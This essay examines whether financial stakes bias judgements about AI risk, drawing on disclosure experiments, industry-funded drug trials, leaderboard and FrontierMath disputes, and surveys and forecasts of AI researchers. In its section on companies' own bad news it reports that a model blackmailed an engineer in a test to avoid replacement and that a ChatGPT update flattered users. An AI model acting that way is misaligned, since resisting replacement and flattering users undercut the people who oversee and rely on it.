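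The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect others to discount what they say, and because they may feel entitled to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. According to Management And Accounting Web, the 2002 article on auditors had already warned that disclosure could make auditors more biased and that investors could not adjust for the bias accurately. In his doctoral dissertation, Cain went on to examine disclosure's shortcomings and the organisational settings that might ease or worsen them.

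People who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest still don't know how much to discount the advice. An investor who reads how many shares Amodei owns can't calculate from that how likely a model is to be safe when he says it is. The guessers would have done better with a closer look at the jar, and the equivalent for AI is access to the model and its test results.

Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure does less harm or even helps:

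- Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased if someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or if people could decide in private.
- In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse.
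- Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias in advisers who are conscious of a duty to put clients first.

A duty to disclose would probably do more good when applied to government advisers and outside safety testers than to founders like Amodei or Musk. Advisers and testers can avoid the conflict of interest by never buying the company's shares, but a founder whose fortune consists of those shares can't easily avoid it.

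### From a $10 lawsuit to a frontier model

In *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, Autor (2006) lists three reservations about the lawsuit experiments: the participants were inexperienced, the stakes were low, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In the 1995 version, each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the students, so a plaintiff who won the judge's award would have received about $3 before legal fees. The later studies of professionals partly address the first reservation, but no experiment could offer participants a stake like a founder's.

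A larger stake gives people more reason to want a particular conclusion, but may also give them more reason to find out the truth. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) asked participants to recognise patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. Participants were worse at recognising the threatening patterns than the harmless ones, especially if the patterns were hard to make out. Larger rewards for accuracy reduced this bias only when extra effort could make a pattern clearer. Extra effort may not help AI developers much, since they have no agreed test of whether a model is safe enough.

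In the same experiments, the bias disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it, which doesn't fit a simple theory of greed. This suggests that the hope of another billion may distort a founder's judgement less than the fear of losing what he has, or that his life's work is dangerous.

AI developers also rarely find out that they were wrong. Babcock and colleagues think that a litigant would need many disappointing verdicts to recognise the bias, and would probably blame the judges first. A company that has safely released ten models has learned little about whether the eleventh could cause a catastrophe, and if it did, the company would discover its mistake too late to prevent it. Even so, the ten safe releases may well make its staff more confident.

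Working in teams under public scrutiny should weaken the bias, because someone is likely to point out a bad argument. But colleagues who own shares in the same company may all have the same bias, and hearing the other side did not remove the debaters' bias. Scrutiny works better if the critics have different stakes and can see the evidence. Some employees told Mills that their companies' unreleased models were unsafe, so owning shares does not stop everyone from voicing doubts. Developers who would die in a catastrophe also have a much stronger reason to be accurate than a student offered a $1 bonus.

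The students all received a finished file, whereas AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own models, so a bias can affect which tests they run. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003) in which people questioned suspects about a mock theft. Interrogators who had heard that 80% of suspects were guilty were more likely to judge a suspect guilty than those who had heard 20%. Observers who only listened to recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator expected innocence, although this difference could be due to chance. The interrogators had a prior belief and no financial stake, so this is closer to a selection effect. If the result carries over to AI companies, an independent reviewer who sees only a company's own tests may come to share the company's optimism.

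In the 1993 lawsuit experiment, the plaintiffs' average guess was 1.6 times the defendants'. If a private stake distorted estimates of AI risk by the same factor, a company that would otherwise put the danger at 10% would put it at about 6%. That would change its decision only if the highest risk it would accept lay between the two figures. A bias of this size could not explain a tenfold gap, such as one person putting the danger at 2% and another at 20%. Either the effect is much larger for frontier AI, which is possible when the evidence is so ambiguous, or most of the gap comes from selection and from differences in what people know.

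None of these experiments involved AI developers, but a similar one with them would be simple to run, and the companies could do it themselves in an afternoon. The experimenters could give safety staff at several companies the same test results, tell one group that the model is their own company's and a second group that it is a rival's, and ask both how likely the model is to cause serious harm. A third group could give an estimate before learning whose model it was.

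## Studies of research and testing paid for by interested parties

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have compared trials funded by drug companies with trials that had other sponsors. Because sponsors aren't assigned at random, these comparisons isolate the effect of funding less well than the experiments with lawsuits and coin jars. But they involve real money and professional researchers, and there are thousands of trials to compare.

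In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies with others for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reports that studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a drug or device worked if its manufacturer had sponsored them. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 company studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to show anything.

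Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company trials and other trials in how well they randomised patients, concealed the assignments or kept track of participants, or in how selectively they reported outcomes. Company trials more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who is receiving the drug. The reviewers concluded that standard checks of study quality cannot explain the gap.

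### How a sound trial can mislead

Sponsors can influence a study's question, design, and analysis, the choice of results to report, and the "spin" in the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). Suppose a new painkiller is no better than an old one. Its maker can compare it with a placebo, or with a weak dose of the old drug, and truthfully report that the new drug worked better. The trial can still be randomized and blinded, so a reviewer whose checklist covers only those features will not notice the unfair comparison.

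The maker can also measure ten outcomes instead of one. If a useless drug has an independent 5% chance of looking good on each outcome, it has about a 40% chance of looking good on at least one. Or the maker can run several small trials and publish only the one that went well. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded studies than in others, which is some direct evidence of spin.

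There is also an innocent explanation for part of the gap. A company with 20 candidate drugs will pay for large trials of the most promising ones, so its trials should succeed more often even without bias. The reviewers' claim that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results is therefore stronger than a comparison without random assignment can support. However, picking better drugs would not explain why the conclusions fit the results less well in sponsored trials.

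Even if bias explained the whole gap between company and independent trials, company trials would still be useful evidence. In an invented example, half of all new drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Company trials give favourable results for 87% and 40%, which makes a favourable result 1.27 times as likely overall as in independent trials. The chance that a drug works is 80% after a favourable independent trial and about 69% after a favourable company trial.

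*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper lists the data as available to others for only five of these 409 trials.

Companies don't always report the larger benefits, though. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found bigger effects in those done without industry money. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. A company that relies on animal results to plan expensive human trials has good reason to want those results to be accurate. An AI company likewise needs accurate tests for its own use,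 whatever it tells the public.

### Passive smoking

The effect was far larger in writing about passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews of the evidence from 1980 to 1995. Authors with links to the tobacco industry were 88 times as likely as others to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful, according to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had funded them.

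The figure of 88 is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than a ratio of percentages would. If 93% of one group and 13% of the other called passive smoking harmless, the odds would be about 13 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 7 in the second, a ratio of nearly 90. Even so, the gap is so large that readers would learn almost nothing from a tobacco-linked author's claim that passive smoking was harmless, because he would probably have made it whatever the evidence showed.

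Part of the reason may be that reviewers have more discretion than people running trials. A trial follows a protocol and produces a number, whereas few of the 106 reviews had searched the evidence systematically, so the reviewers could choose which studies to believe. A later, very small comparison of reviews of artificially sweetened drinks fits this explanation. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* found that three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others, and that most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias.

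If the risk of bias depends on how much discretion a company has, its safety report on a new AI model should worry readers more than the model's score on a standard test, because in the report the company also decides what result would count as alarming and how to describe it.

### How much AI research companies pay for

Companies have become deeply involved in AI research over the past two decades. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's.

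Industry's share of the published research depends on whether one counts money or people:

- Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted money. They searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.
- Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted people. They examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, and found at least one author with a company affiliation on 28% of them. The share peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still over a third in 2024.

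The first method misses a lot, because company employees rarely acknowledge their salaries as funding. The second counts a paper with one company author and nine academics the same as a paper by ten company employees. Only 2.7% of the papers Bosten and Kleinberg studied had no academic authors.

Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be publishing more through their own channels, so the fall in funded papers after 2020 may not mean that companies are doing less research. If they are publishing more this way, companies increasingly decide which findings readers see, and conference reviewers do not check those findings first.

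About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. This could reflect undue influence, but companies also have more computing power and can hire excellent researchers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture* (2023) cites earlier work showing that academics with industry funding publish more, and that the money lets them study more novel questions. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020), however, warns that research agendas can drift towards what companies want to know. This can happen even if every paper in the field is honest.

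No study seems to have tested whether company-linked AI papers reach more favourable conclusions, so AI has no equivalent of Cochrane's 1.27 for medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg leave the question of whether industry authors present their findings differently to future research. Bias of this kind is easier to study in medicine because most trial reports state their funding and many trials measure the same outcomes. The main association for natural language processing did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

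Many AI papers compare several companies' models on the same task, as some drug trials compare rival drugs. Researchers could probably collect these comparisons and test whether a company's model ranks higher in papers by its own staff than in papers by outsiders.

### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types in a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

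A company could test many versions of a model privately before a release and then publish only the one it preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on two million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested ten. It found no university laboratories testing private versions during the same period.

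Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If luck varies scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the higher score from two equally good versions will be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest from 27 will be about 20 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. Two identical copies of a model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

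LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores differed by less than the margin of error. They did, but a company that can choose whichever copy scored higher by chance benefits from that error.

The operators' better reply is that voting continues after the release. If a company picks its winner after 3,000 votes, the boost from luck will halve by 6,000 votes and fall to a tenth by 30,000. In LMArena's simulation, the boost was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but *Feedback on Figure 7*, a note setting out LMArena's objections, points out that those gains depended on the spread of scores assumed in the simulation.

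A boost of 11 points could still change who comes first. In March 2026 the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, and the top two were 8 points apart, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). The boost is also largest in the days after a launch, when customers and journalists are most likely to look at the rankings.

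LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the version voters prefer also does best on other tasks, but it may not. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on questions and votes from the site, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the related test had only 500 questions and used an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to the real leaderboard.

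The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that any company may submit as many private versions as the site can handle, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. But the right to enter 27 versions helps Meta much more than it helps a university that has only one. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first response on social media did not address the unpublished scores, which would help people judge how well companies were doing.

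Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena had its reputation to defend. Cohere's stake probably helped the research, since its staff began investigating after noticing that the site showed users their model less often than rival models. LMArena's staff then had a strong reason to look for mistakes in the paper. Outsiders could also check much of the argument.

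After the dispute, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena did not agree to publish every private score. Its September 2025 policy still limited the leaderboard to generally available models, so readers could not see how many attempts a company had made to get a high score.

### FrontierMath

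OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI created to test AI models. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the problems private so that companies can't train their models on the answers. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25% of the problems, when other models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI had paid for them.

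Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

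OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems. In its reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch mentioned that OpenAI employees had publicly called the test "strongly held out", which was true only if the company kept that promise. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the institute should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, according to The Decoder.

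Epoch later used the held-back solutions to check for cheating. A model that had learned the answers in training should do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others. Epoch published this comparison for two later models in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
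|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did worse on the problems that OpenAI could have used. GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat better on them in the easier tiers, but neither of its differences was statistically significant. The held-back Tier 4 problems may have been easier. These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely for the two models, but they cannot show what happened with o3.

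The o3 score was misleading, but cheating isn't needed to explain why. When Epoch tested the version OpenAI released, it scored about 10%, according to BusinessGhana. OpenAI had probably reached 25% with a version that used more computing power. Its chief research officer had mentioned "aggressive" settings at the time, and the company had also published a lower figure close to Epoch's, but the public remembered the higher one.

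The benchmark also contained honest mistakes. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the full set of problems, and that in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. An investigator looking only for OpenAI's influence could have missed these errors, which were a larger problem.

### Companies that measure themselves

Forecasters of a singularity want to know how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, but the companies hold nearly all the relevant data. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's code. Even if that figure is accurate, it may be a poor measure of how much faster development has become. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code is now the bottleneck, because people still have to do it. If writing code took 30% of a project's time and AI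 reduced that to nothing, the project would finish only 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how far it has automated its own research, and uses its own models to make the ratings. These models may overlook mistakes that they would make themselves. A constant bias would distort the index's level more than its trend. But if Anthropic switched to a newer model that gave higher ratings, the index could rise without any change in the work. Outside engineers could check for such biases by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

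It is hard to say which way Anthropic's stake would push the index. A high figure should please investors betting on self-improving AI, and strengthens the company's argument for an international means of slowing AI development. A low figure would reassure people who fear losing control of AI. An outsider who suspects bias therefore can't correct for it simply by lowering the number.

Developers also influence what their AI systems say about themselves, including whether they have feelings. A company has a reason to train its chatbot to deny having feelings, because people who thought it could suffer might demand limits on how the company trains, copies and deletes it. But the company may also gain if the chatbot hints that it has feelings, since a lonely user may talk longer, and pay for longer, if it seems to care. Saying that nobody knows may be the most honest answer, and it also avoids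 offending either group of customers.

The system's answer would be weak evidence even without these incentives, because the system learned to write from people who often describe their own feelings. Developers could make the answer slightly more informative by publishing how they trained the system to discuss the subject and by letting researchers compare the system with versions that did not have that training.

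### Bad news from the companies themselves

Companies do publish findings that make them look bad. Many appear in system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic reported in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that, in one fictional scenario, the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. OpenAI reported in its card for o3 that, when answering questions about people, the model made false claims about twice as often as an earlier model, o1. After withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI admitted that before the launch some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off.

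A tobacco company like those in Yampolskiy's parallel would have kept quiet about most of this, so the disclosures are evidence against the crudest version of the claim. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a less candid company would also have disclosed. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or selective, and that a candid company publishes 90% of its unflattering findings while a selective one publishes 30%. One published unflattering finding then raises the chance that the company is candid from 50% to 75%.

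But selective companies more readily publish bad news that does them little harm. If a selective company had an 80% chance of publishing a particular finding, seeing it in print raises the chance that the company is candid to only 53%.

By this test, OpenAI's figures on false claims are fairly good evidence of candour, because they could have put off paying customers. The admission about flattery is weaker evidence, because users had already noticed the problem and OpenAI had to explain it. The blackmail result is harder to judge. It alarmed many people, but Anthropic markets itself as the company that takes such dangers seriously, and a frightening test result also makes a model seem powerful.

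Readers of a system card still cannot tell whether the company left out any tests. Medicine has partly solved this problem by asking researchers to register trials before they begin, so that others can notice when a result is missing. AI companies could likewise publish a list of safety tests before training ends, with the details of dangerous tests shared only with outside evaluators. A company could still choose easy tests, but it could no longer quietly drop a test because the model had failed it.

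## Surveys and forecasts by people with and without a stake

If private stakes distort judgement, people at AI companies should differ from people who do similar research elsewhere in how dangerous they think the technology is and when they expect it to arrive. Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys on both subjects, but few of the published results compare them by employer.

### Company researchers and university researchers

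The most useful comparison is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London study of 4,260 survey responses from mid-2024. The response rate was 7.6%, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if their stake in the industry influenced their views. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4%), even though AI companies presumably gain from hype.

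Academics and industry researchers differed little on whether companies should need creators' explicit permission to train AI on their work, with 47% and 43% saying yes, respectively. Employers have a much more direct interest in this question, because such a rule would cost AI companies a great deal. If employers strongly influenced researchers' beliefs, the gap should have been wider.

The gap between AI researchers and the public was far wider. About 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. The researchers may know more about AI, or people who already like AI may choose to study it. But academics also depend on AI for their careers and grants, as Yampolskiy pointed out, so a comparison between companies and universities would not reveal any bias that both groups share.

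Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, or 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), that round brought the date forward five years, to 2042, with a response rate of 10% and 1,580 usable responses.

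These headline dates combine answers from researchers at companies and universities. The survey team also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team finds people to survey. The researchers with the largest private stakes are therefore the most likely to be missing.

Comparing the dates forecast by company staff and academics would also require asking both groups the same question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for an achievement to reach a given probability, and asked the other half how probable the same achievement was by a given year. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. If company staff had answered one version and academics the other, the wording alone could have produced a 17-year gap between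 them.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) took part. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

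The panel named the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as most responsible for reducing the dangers. It would be useful to know whether the developers' own staff agreed, but the study's main results do not separate the answers by employer.

### Estimates of extinction

Some people at AI companies give very high estimates of the danger, although the simplest version of the belief effect predicts low ones. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several high estimates, including those of Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table sets them beside survey results and a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe. The tournament included superforecasters, people with a record of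 unusually accurate predictions.

| Who | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% (median) |
| 15 specialists in existential risk | The same | 4.75% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of human power, with no deadline | 10% (median) |
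| Dario Amodei | AI destroys humanity | 10% to 25% |
| Evan Hubinger | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, with no stated deadline | About 50% |

These people answered different questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. In one experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Still, the table gives no evidence that working for an AI company prevents people from giving a high estimate.

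The company researchers in the table also chose to speak, and engineers who think the danger is negligible have little reason to give an interview about extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12. Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and safety teams are over-represented.

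High estimates also do not rule out a weighting effect, and the people who give them still need a reason to continue their work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger. That belief may well be true, but it is also the one a worried employee would most like to hold, because it lets him keep his job with a clear conscience.

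### Predicting a rescue before death

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that her colleagues expected to be able to copy their minds into computers around their seventieth birthdays. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and the writer Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law. According to this "law", people place the singularity just within their own lifetimes because they want it to save them.

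The inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope of survival might explain his forecast of machine intelligence, though one well-chosen example proves little about forecasters in general. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, has predicted since 1999 that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, when he would be 81. He has also co-written a book on how to live long enough to benefit from such advances. His job at Google cannot explain the forecast, because Google did not hire him until 2012.

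The claim is testable because it implies that older people should predict a nearer singularity. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 can wait 50 years for it, but a 60-year-old with the same expectation can wait only 20. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Where they knew the predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. If the claim held, the dates should have clustered shortly before the predictors' expected deaths.

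Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the law, since the dates were spread widely on both sides. But they found that more than a third of the predictors expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after they made the prediction. This suggests a different private stake, since a machine due in 20 years is close enough to attract interest and funding, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before the prediction can be checked.

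The test covered only people who chose to publish a date, and it can't rule out wishful thinking by individuals. It would also be much less informative today, because a forecast of superhuman AI in 2030 falls within the expected lifetime of nearly every living forecaster, whatever their motive. Hope of survival could still affect forecasters who are very old or seriously ill, but a healthy founder in his forties can expect to be alive in both 2027 and 2042, so that hope gives him little reason to predict the earlier date.

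### Who has been right so far

A better way to judge forecasts is to wait for their deadlines. In late 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. No system fitted this description in any ordinary sense when the year ended. Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline of the end of 2027 has not yet passed.

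Amodei has also made a narrower forecast that is easier to check. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic put the share of its own code written by AI at just over 80%, and its staff probably use AI more than most programmers do. His forecast was too early, but it was much more accurate than that of anyone who had dismissed the idea.

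Independent forecasters have often made the opposite mistake of underestimating AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, repeatedly asks a panel of experts for predictions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. On a set of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published those predictions in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

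The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them. If other mathematicians confirm the proof that Anthropic's employee presented with Claude, AI will have done this 14 years before that date.

Superforecasters have made similar mistakes. In the 2022 tournament they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters, who perhaps had the least to gain from AI, were therefore more surprised by its progress than the specialists were. This doesn't show that their estimate of extinction risk was too low, because a forecaster can misjudge AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about extinction.

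People who already expected rapid AI progress made better forecasts for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in its earlier survey was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less.

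Presumably few of them held a founder's stake, yet their dates were much closer to Amodei's than to the average academic's, so a short timeline is not in itself a sign of bias. Company leaders can also see unreleased models, which gives them a legitimate reason to expect faster progress than outsiders do. However, benchmarks are easier to predict than the social changes Musk and Amodei had in mind, and the panel may still be right about working hours.

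A leader's forecast can also help make itself true. If investors believe that superhuman AI is two years away, they may supply the money that brings it closer. The forecast would then look accurate even if the leader made it mainly to raise funds.

### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Some critics think that company warnings about extinction are also a sales pitch, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying or investing in. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that institutes studying AI's hazards help the industry spread speculation about its products, and notes that the technology sector has funded the study of existential risk. Tom's Hardware reported a related charge that leading companies want strict rules because these would hurt cheaper rivals.

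O'Donovan and colleagues add that a few powerful voices dominate the debate and draw attention away from more ordinary harms. When they asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry, only 3% chose existential risk, while 11% chose malicious use and 9% misinformation.

People with no AI product to advertise voiced fears about AI before the AI companies existed. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but only if it remained controllable. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman privately emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI.

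Many people who give similar warnings have no obvious reason to promote an AI company. Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, has called the industry's current course "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, thinks a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate". The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was also 10%, though without a deadline, and probably few respondents expected to gain commercially from their answers.

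Others have risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he didn't know then that OpenAI would later let him keep the shares.

If executives exaggerate the danger to impress customers, as the marketing theory holds, they should sound calmer in private. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, says that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press while "the same people express fear privately", and that their fear is "not a marketing stunt". He is only one witness, but internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could settle the question.

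Even a sincere warning can be good for business, so it helps to consider what would happen if people acted on it. Coxon's claim that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is acting responsibly would help neither company if customers believed it. Irving told Reuters that the companies overstate how far the danger is a coordination problem, since any of them could stop by itself. A company would be unlikely to use either claim as advertising.

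### What critics and forecasters stand to gain

Critics of AI companies and the people who survey experts also have stakes. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the 2023 AI Impacts survey. A finding that researchers were unconcerned would have weakened the case for that work. AI Impacts took some precautions, such as keeping its invitations vague so that replies would not come mainly from people worried about extinction. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

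Not all of these funders' interests favour alarming conclusions. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in Anthropic. A rise in Anthropic's value can therefore increase the money available for research into whether Anthropic is dangerous. It is hard to say which conclusion this favours.

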